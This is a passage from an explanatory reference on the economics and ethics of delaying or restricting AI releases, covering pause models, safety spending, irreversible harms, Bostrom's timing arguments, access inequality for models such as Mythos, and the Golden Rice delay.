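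Houlden then considers an AI that brings 30% growth. He finds that a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The pause raises the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowers it by around 0.4% in some of the others.

He also calculated the best length of pause if the risk fell by 10% or 20% a year while people waited. He first reported that pausing was never best at higher values of γ. In August 2025 he added a correction, because the choices his code had produced were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. With the new code, a pause is best in some of the cases where he had reported otherwise.

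The correction can make a large difference. With a discount rate of 2% and risk falling at 10% a year, the corrected model's best pause is about 15 years whether γ is 2 or 3. When γ is 2, this pause lowers the total extinction risk from about 2.4% to 1.4%, even though people then run the safer AI for longer. A six-month pause also helps slightly in that case, which casts doubt on Houlden's less favourable results for short pauses.

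The long pause is best here partly because people lose little by waiting. Ordinary growth is already making them richer, and the model contains no medicine that could save their lives in the meantime.

### What lower risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. US agencies value preventing one expected death at around $10m. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

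At the same price, a delay that lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $10,000 per American, or 12% of one year's GDP. Anyone who thinks the delay would cost more than that needs another reason to support it, such as concern for future generations.

Jones compares the danger with COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity to avoid the disease. The comparison understates the case for spending on AI safety in one way, because COVID-19 mostly killed old people, whereas extinction would also kill the young. But Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People also had a fairly good idea that staying at home would reduce infections, while they know much less about what a dollar of AI safety research achieves.

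In his main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction that materialises after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. Including an equal number of future people raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

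Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. His case for spending heavily is therefore strong only if safety work is at least moderately effective.

### Damage that people cannot undo

People can have a good reason to wait even if γ is zero, meaning that gains and losses count equally at any level of wealth. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast different sectors of the economy should adopt a new technology that might be harmful. If the harm appears, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely the harm becomes, so waiting gives people information about the risk.

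A sector should adopt the technology when:

*extra output now > yearly chance of being trapped × (future output of the old technology + future damage beyond what the new one produces)*

The yearly chance of being trapped depends on how likely a disaster is, how soon it would arrive, and how likely it is that the sector could not switch back. The two terms in brackets are present values.

Suppose the old technology produces 100 units a year and its output grows by 1% a year. The new one produces 110 and grows faster, but a disaster would make it do damage worth 165. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 10% a year, and the sector has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. With a discount rate of 5%, these are the best waiting times:

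| Yearly growth of the new technology | Best wait before adoption |
|---|---|
| 3% | 8 years |
| 4% | 9 years |
| 4.9% | 23 years |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a surprising result from Acemoglu and Lensman, that it can be better to delay a more promising technology for longer. In their model the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a few years' delay makes little difference. The result would be weaker if better technology also made the damage easier to repair.

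Acemoglu and Lensman recommend gradual adoption, not a general halt. A regulator that cannot tax each sector separately can still improve matters by keeping the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the danger looks small enough.

Their argument works only if people can learn about the danger without using the technology widely. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm becomes visible only through use. Suppose AI brings $10bn of benefit in each of two periods but has a 40% chance of also doing $30bn of damage in each. Full adoption loses $2bn on average in the first period. People can then stop if the damage has appeared and continue if it hasn't, so the second period is worth $6bn on average. Without discounting, adopting AI immediately gains $4bn on average over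 both periods, and it remains worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 50%.

If people could not reverse their decision, full adoption in the first period would be best only up to a 20% chance of harm. At a 30% chance, it would be best to start with about 58% of full adoption, which would provide some information while limiting the damage they could not undo.

Gans's argument suits AI tutoring or customer service, where a regulator can often limit or withdraw a harmful product. Extinction is different because nobody would survive to learn from it. Releasing a model's weights openly falls in between, since people would learn from the harm but could not recall the model. A trial with limited access can sometimes provide the same information as a full release at less risk, if the trial users face the same problems as everyone else.

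### Ten million years of delay

Extinction also prevents future people from existing. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that this loss should dominate the decision for anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing. If humanity eventually settles other star systems, it could support an enormous number of people. Even a short delay in settling them would prevent a huge number of lives, but extinction would prevent all future lives. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

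If the future could last a billion years at a steady level of wellbeing, a 10-million-year delay would lose 1% of its value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain about the same amount. This holds whatever the future's total value, because both amounts are proportional to it.

The conclusion requires people who might never exist to count as much as people alive today, with no discounting for time. Bostrom's 2026 model gives possible people no weight, which is the main reason it favours waits of months or years instead of millions of years. The 2003 argument also assumes that humanity survives the delay. If AI would end other threats of extinction, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, waiting for it exposes people to those threats for longer:

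| Yearly chance of extinction from other causes | Longest delay worth a one-point cut in AI risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10 million years |
| 1 in 300,000 | About 3,000 years |
| 0.01% | About 100 years |
| 0.1% | About 10 years |

The second row roughly matches Growiec and Prettner's view that humanity could expect to survive natural dangers for at least a few hundred thousand years. The last row uses the background rate from Binder's example in the previous section. Even at that rate, a delay of several years is worthwhile if it lowers the danger from AI by a percentage point.

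AI might not end the other threats. It could help people design vaccines or enforce disarmament, but Growiec and Prettner point out that it could also help them design pathogens, or it could make nuclear escalation more likely. If the other threats would be just as large after AI arrives, delaying AI does not add to them. An advocate of speed therefore has to show that AI would reduce them.

Some economists reach a similar conclusion about growth in general. Jones describes work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggesting that humanity may now be advanced enough to endanger itself but too poor to spend enough on safety. Faster growth could then shorten the dangerous period. This argument is fairly persuasive for growth that makes people richer without creating new dangers, but much less so for growth that comes from the dangerous technology itself.

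A delay could also become permanent. A commenter on the forum post *Deconfusing Pauses* argues that an indefinite ban on advanced AI would require either stopping scientific progress altogether or constantly monitoring every person and computer, and thinks either outcome would destroy most of humanity's potential. This is a good objection to a ban with no conditions for ending it, but a weak one to a pause of a few years.

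### Whether the restriction lowers total risk

Large stakes do not make a restriction effective. If a rival would release an equally dangerous system on the same day, withholding one model does not change the risk of extinction. If the restriction lets a less careful developer take the lead, the risk rises, and the value of future generations becomes an argument against the restriction. Someone who relies on Bostrom's 2003 argument therefore needs good evidence about whether a restriction would raise or lower the risk, because mistakenly raising it would do as much harm as lowering it by the same amount would do good.

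The disagreement usually comes down to premises that people could test, at least in part:

| Position | Premise it needs | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the danger for the sake of wealth | γ is close to 1 | How people at different incomes trade money for safety |
| Accept the danger for the sake of longer lives | AI cuts death rates long before ordinary medicine would | How much sooner patients receive treatments because of AI |
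| Wait to learn more | People can discover the harm without wide use | How often testers found past harms before release |
| Wait for the sake of future people | The delay lowers the total risk of extinction | Whether safety research speeds up and rivals also hold back |
| Hurry to escape other dangers | AI removes more danger than it adds | Whether defences improve faster than weapons |

Evidence cannot settle how much future people should count. But people who disagree about that may still agree to support a delay that would greatly improve safety while giving up few benefits, or to reject one that would only change which company launches first.

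### Misuse short of extinction

Most of the harms that people fear from current AI systems fall short of extinction. Gans notes that lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks resemble problems from earlier information technology. People can usually recover from a wave of fraud or a hospital's computer failure, although some victims never do. For these harms, an analyst can compare expected gains and losses in the ordinary way, and a restriction that blocks a lot of legitimate work may easily do more harm than it prevents.

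Pandemics are harder to classify. Clancy's results showed that a very small chance of extinction can turn a year of science from a net benefit into a net harm, but a restriction on a virology model may be justifiable without that argument. If the restriction lowered every American's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, it would prevent about 3,400 expected deaths, worth $34bn at Jones's value per life. The developer would still have to weigh that sum against the value of the delayed research, but neither figure would depend on people who do not yet exist.

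## Who bears the cost of waiting

A restriction that prevents deaths valued at $34bn and forgoes research valued at $20bn has a net benefit of $14bn. But the people it protects may not be the patients who wait for the research, so it can leave many people worse off despite the net benefit. Its effects can differ by age, health, income and country.

### The same launch at different ages

The following example is this reference's own. It concerns superintelligence, and compares launching it now with never launching it. Suppose success adds 20 years to everyone's life and failure kills everyone at once. Someone with *R* years left gains expected years of life when:

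*(1 − risk) × (R + 20) > R, so risk < 20 ÷ (R + 20)*

| Years left without a launch | Highest risk worth taking | Change in expected years at a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | +11 |
| 20 | 50% | +8 |
| 40 | 33% | +2 |
| 60 | 25% | −4 |

At a 30% risk, a population split evenly between people with 10 and 60 years left would gain an average of 3.5 expected years per person, even though everyone in the younger half would lose four. If the younger people outnumbered the older ones by more than 11 to 4, the population would lose expected years overall.

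Age matters in the same way when waiting allows time for safety research. With no discounting and an initial launch risk of 20% that falls by 20% a year, Bostrom's timing formula gives a best wait of 4.9 years for people with 60 years left to live, 3.2 years for people with 40, and no wait for people with 10. During a 4.9-year wait, about 39% of the people with 10 years left would die, compared with 8% of those with 60.

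### The old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, if they consider only their own prospects. Some of them cannot wait long, and others have less to lose. Suppose two people each have 40 years left, and success would give both of them 60 years in full health. The highest risk of death worth taking is 40% for the one who now lives at 90% of full health and 80% for the one who lives at 30%.

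He then adds prioritarian weighting, which counts a gain for more when it goes to someone worse off. The worse off tend to gain most from an early launch, so this weighting makes the best launch date earlier.

People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. Bostrom makes this point in reply to the possible objection that younger populations might give poor people more reason to wait. The gap is much narrower than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which is more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

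A more serious problem is that poor people gain only if the new medicine reaches them. In the 20-year example, someone with 40 years left who was sure to receive it could accept a risk of up to 33%. With a one-in-four chance, the limit would be 11%. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more than others, but he leaves that question out of his paper. His argument is therefore stronger for old people in rich countries than for poor people elsewhere.

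People also care about each other. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandson's sake, while he might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### Whose life counts as short

Prioritarian weighting requires a decision about who is worse off, and Bostrom considers four ways to bring length of life into it:

| What makes someone worse off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
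|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, mainly people around 80 | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Dying before about 70 | The young | Significantly later |

Bostrom rejects counting the years someone has already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 from the same genetic condition, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose just because the child has lived for less time.

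The last row shows the "full cup" view, on which a life is like a cup that is full at about 70. Dying earlier is bad, but living much longer is not significantly better. On a strict version, a healthy 20-year-old who expects to reach 80 gains nothing from 20 more years, so longer life alone could not justify any risk to her. A 75-year-old would also gain nothing from the extra years, but would lose nothing by dying. A 40-year-old with an illness that will kill him at 50 could still accept a risk of up to 67%, because success would take him to 70. The view therefore shifts priority from the old to the young, including young people too ill to wait.

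Bostrom thinks the view appeals to people because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligent medicine might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health during the rest of it. This is good evidence that years after 70 matter to the people living them. But someone could accept this and still think a 20-year-old has a stronger claim to reach 70 than an 80-year-old has to reach 100.

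### Countries and companies outside the programme

When a company withholds one model, the delay is much shorter, and the main divide is between organisations that get early access and those that don't. In April 2026, several US banks had Claude Mythos Preview while European banks were still waiting, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that ten days after the model's announcement, three large Indian payment companies were asking for it so they could look for flaws in their own systems.

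*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) estimates what firms lose when they are excluded. It compares large US firms in the Mythos programme with Chinese and Russian firms, which Anthropic's terms barred. Relative to the barred firms, those with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their software. Some of the benefit spread further, because researchers who no longer needed to search the partners' code looked for flaws elsewhere. The comparison with excluded firms makes this better evidence than the partners' own counts. But it measures flaws removed, not attacks prevented, and Chinese firms are far more able to build a substitute than most of the organisations left out.

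African organisations had fewer alternatives. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the Mythos programme included no African organisation, and that no African government could change this by changing its own policy. In June, Anthropic added partners in more than 15 countries, and each partner had to meet its security requirements. These requirements are reasonable for a powerful hacking tool, but they favour organisations that are already well protected.

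Identity checks can create a similar divide. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that AI companies ask for biosafety certificates before answering the riskiest biology questions. The main difficulty is that some researchers may live in countries that don't issue the right certificate. Wybitul suggests that companies approve them by hand in the meantime. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since an ordinary identity check costs less than $2 per user.

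Countries can also lose access they already have. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes access to the best AI models as an increasingly important part of national cyber defence, and warns that suppliers can revoke it. For example, an order from Washington cut off customers everywhere from Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. A country could prepare by running an open-weight model itself, but the largest ones need dozens of AI chips, and exporting governments can block those sales too.

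Nobody has measured what people in the affected countries lose because of these exclusions. An older dispute over a genetically modified crop gives some idea of how to measure this and what can go wrong.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Researchers announced a prototype of the rice in 2000, but environmental groups such as Greenpeace opposed it, and by 2012 no country had approved it for farming.

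Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated India's losses from a ten-year delay in introducing Golden Rice. They measured health losses in disability-adjusted life years, each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Using pessimistic assumptions from an earlier study, they calculated that the rice would eventually save about 204,000 of these years annually. They then moved the start of the benefits from 2002 to 2012. They estimated that India lost 2.04 million healthy years through the delay, or 1.42 million after discounting at 3% a year. Some of that loss falls after 2012, because farmers would have adopted the rice gradually.

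They also estimated how much the Indian government must have feared the rice to keep it waiting. In their model, the government suspects that the rice will impose some large, irreversible cost. There is a 50% chance that the suspicion is wrong, and the government expects to find out after ten years on average. It approves the rice immediately only if:

*feared cost < net benefit × (discount rate + 0.5 × h) ÷ (discount rate + h)*

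Here *h*, the yearly rate at which the answer arrives, is 0.1. The net benefit is $2.76bn, so the feared cost must have been at least $1.7bn, or about $199m a year over the decade. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this figure as a measure of the opposition's power. The $1.7bn is the least the government would have had to fear if it was weighing costs and benefits in this way, while the delay itself cost about $707m in their model. An interviewer for Resource (2015) mistook the $1.7bn for the value of the lost health.

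The weakest assumption is that farmers could have planted the rice in 2002. The researchers Stone and Glover write in *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe* (The Conversation) that the prototype contained far too little beta carotene. Scientists had an improved version by 2005, but breeders found that the inserted genes lowered its yield. They had to start again with a different version, which grew adequately in field trials by 2017. On that timetable, opponents could have caused little of the delay before 2012.

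*Golden Rice* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2016) replies that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002, and that regulation slowed the breeding too. Because regulators approved each genetic insertion separately, developers worked on one at a time instead of testing several together. This reply is fairly persuasive about the years lost to the low-yielding version, but it doesn't show that the rice would otherwise have been ready in 2002. If regulation and opposition caused three years of delay instead of ten, the same method gives a discounted loss of about 470,000 years of healthy life.

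Stone and Glover also doubt that the rice would have helped the children who needed it most. The body needs fat to absorb vitamin A, and these children often eat little fat. Many of their families own no land to grow the rice on and may be unable to pay extra for it in a shop. The Philippines halved its rate of childhood vitamin A deficiency with ordinary nutrition programmes. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that the deficiency remains widespread in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and that the alternatives are likely to be expensive.

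Opponents more clearly caused a later delay. The Philippines approved commercial planting in July 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the rice there. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the ruling was still in force in December 2025 while the Supreme Court reviewed it.

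Golden Rice is good evidence that the harm from blocking a technology can fall on poor people who have little say in the decision, but much weaker evidence of how large that harm is. As with Golden Rice, estimating how much an AI restriction harms poor patients requires estimating when a delayed treatment would have been ready and how many of those patients would have received it.

### Who pays for an early release

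Poor and badly defended people can also lose when a company releases a model early. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* warns that once other developers have models like Mythos, attackers will benefit before under-resourced defenders do, because attackers need nobody's approval. A small hospital that can't get the model during a restriction may therefore be among the first victims after it ends. A pandemic would probably kill more people where hospitals are scarce. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off when counting forgone benefits has to do the same when counting these losses.

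Some of the people who gain most from an early release face little of the danger. An AI company's shareholders earn money from every month of sales, while other people suffer most of the fraud and extortion that the model makes easier. Bostrom notes that participants in a successful launch of superintelligence might get a disproportionate share of the profits and glory. One reader of his paper added that rapid development could hurt people alive today through unemployment and concentrated power, harms that his models leave out.

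Few of the people exposed to these dangers have agreed to them. Even the worldwide majority consent that Häggström demands for superintelligence might not protect the young. In the 20-year example, anyone with less than about 47 years left to live gains from a launch at a 30% risk, and that probably includes most adults. Children would have no vote, and these adults would approve the launch if they considered only their own life expectancy. Real voters might well refuse, because they care about their children or doubt that the medicine will work.

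Patients who die waiting for a treatment did not agree to the delay either. But people can usually refuse a treatment once it exists, while nobody can opt out of a pandemic. This makes the lack of consent a stronger objection to releasing a dangerous virology model than to selling Golden Rice, which shoppers could choose not to buy. The Philippine court had a wider concern. Bautista, a journalist in Manila, reports that it cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, and shoppers can't prevent a crop from affecting the environment just by not buying it. But if regulators demanded full certainty about every new technology, they would approve almost nothing, and the people waiting for those technologies would have no say.

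### Whether blocking a benefit is a harm

Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. If they are right, the value of a delay depends on whether a restriction harms the people who would have benefited or only fails to help them.

Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* treats opponents of the crop as responsible for the healthy years of life lost in India. Readers of Bostrom's paper debated a similar question about AI. One said that anyone who stopped a cure from being developed would have harmed him if he then died of cancer. Another replied that the disease is to blame. A patient can sue the factory whose chemicals caused her cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure.

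The first reader answered that the scientist merely stops helping, whereas a government that bans research uses force. He compared the ban to holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation. His critic pointed out that a surgeon who walks out halfway through also harms the patient, without using force. Forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but in the critic's view it doesn't harm the people who might have benefited from later discoveries.

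The critic is right that force alone doesn't decide the matter. The patient's existing entitlements seem to matter more. A hospital that loses an AI model mid-project has a stronger complaint than one that never had it, even if both lose the same amount. That would make withdrawing a model worse than delaying its release. The retired scientist also seems more like a company that keeps its own model private than like a government that forbids a sale both the company and the laboratory want.

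Misuse is just as hard to classify. When a criminal uses a released model to attack a hospital, the criminal does the harm. The company made the attack easier, and a government that allowed the release failed to prevent it. Someone who calls the loss of medicines through delay only a failure to help should explain why the government's failure to stop the criminal is anything more.

The choice can change the answer. In the first section's invented example, a one-year restriction on one model prevented $2bn of misuse and forwent $3bn of benefit. Suppose a harm counts for twice as much as a failure to help:

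| How someone classifies the two losses | Weighted misuse prevented | Weighted benefit forgone | Net delay value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are harms, or neither is | $2bn or $4bn | $3bn or $6bn | −$1bn or −$2bn |
| Only misuse is a harm | $4bn | $3bn | +$1bn |
| Only blocking the benefit is a harm | $2bn | $6bn | −$4bn |

If only misuse counts as a harm, delay changes from a net loss to a net benefit once harms are given more than 1.5 times the weight of failures to help. Somebody who judges policies purely by their results would weight the two equally, since a patient's death is the same outcome whether it is classed as a harm or a failure to help.

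### How weights change the sign

To include distribution in a calculation, an analyst works out the result for each group separately, multiplies it by a weight, and then adds up the groups:

*weighted net delay value = sum over groups of weight × (harm avoided − benefit forgone)*

Poorer people can be given a larger weight for two separate reasons. The first is that extra money helps them more. The curvature parameter γ represents this effect, giving a group with half the average income a weight of 2 if γ is 1 and 4 if γ is 2. The second is that poorer people are worse off overall, which prioritarians count as a reason for further weight. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi. Even if $100 would help her as much as it would help a poor person, a prioritarian would rather give it to the poor person.

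These invented results for a one-year restriction on a single model show when a weight on the poorer group matters:

| Situation | Richer group | Poorer group | Unweighted total | Weight that changes the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer defenders lose a tool they need | +$3bn | −$2bn | +$1bn | 1.5 |
| Poorer people are the main victims of misuse | −$3bn | +$2bn | −$1bn | 1.5 |
| Both groups are safer | +$3bn | +$2bn | +$5bn | None |
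| Poorer defenders lose more than richer ones gain | +$2bn | −$3bn | −$1bn | None above 1 |

Giving the poorer group extra weight can turn a total gain into a loss, or a loss into a gain, only when that group's own result is the opposite of the total. The weighting doesn't inherently favour restriction or release. A policymaker can also change the results themselves. If a company paid security firms to run the model for small hospitals, the poorer group's $2bn loss might shrink enough that the extra weight no longer changed whether the total was a gain or a loss.

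The same applies to age. At a 40% risk in the 20-year example, people with 10 years left to live gain eight expected years, and people with 60 years left lose 12. If the two groups are the same size and their years count equally, launching superintelligence is a mistake, but it becomes worthwhile if the older group's years count for more than 1.5 times as much. At a 30% risk, launching is worthwhile if everyone's years count equally, but someone drawn to the full cup view could reverse that result by counting the younger group's years for more than 2.75 times as much.

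Leaving out income weights also biases the total when benefits are measured in money. Wesseler and Zilberman valued a healthy year in India at $500. Wesseler told Resource that this figure reflects labour productivity, not his own ethical view. Jones valued a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. At that price, the 1.42 million healthy years would be worth about $356bn instead of $0.7bn. An analyst who uses these prices to total the losses from a worldwide delay counts one American year as much as 500 Indian years. Counting life years directly avoids this, but the analyst should not then apply income weights, because the count doesn't contain the bias they are meant to correct.
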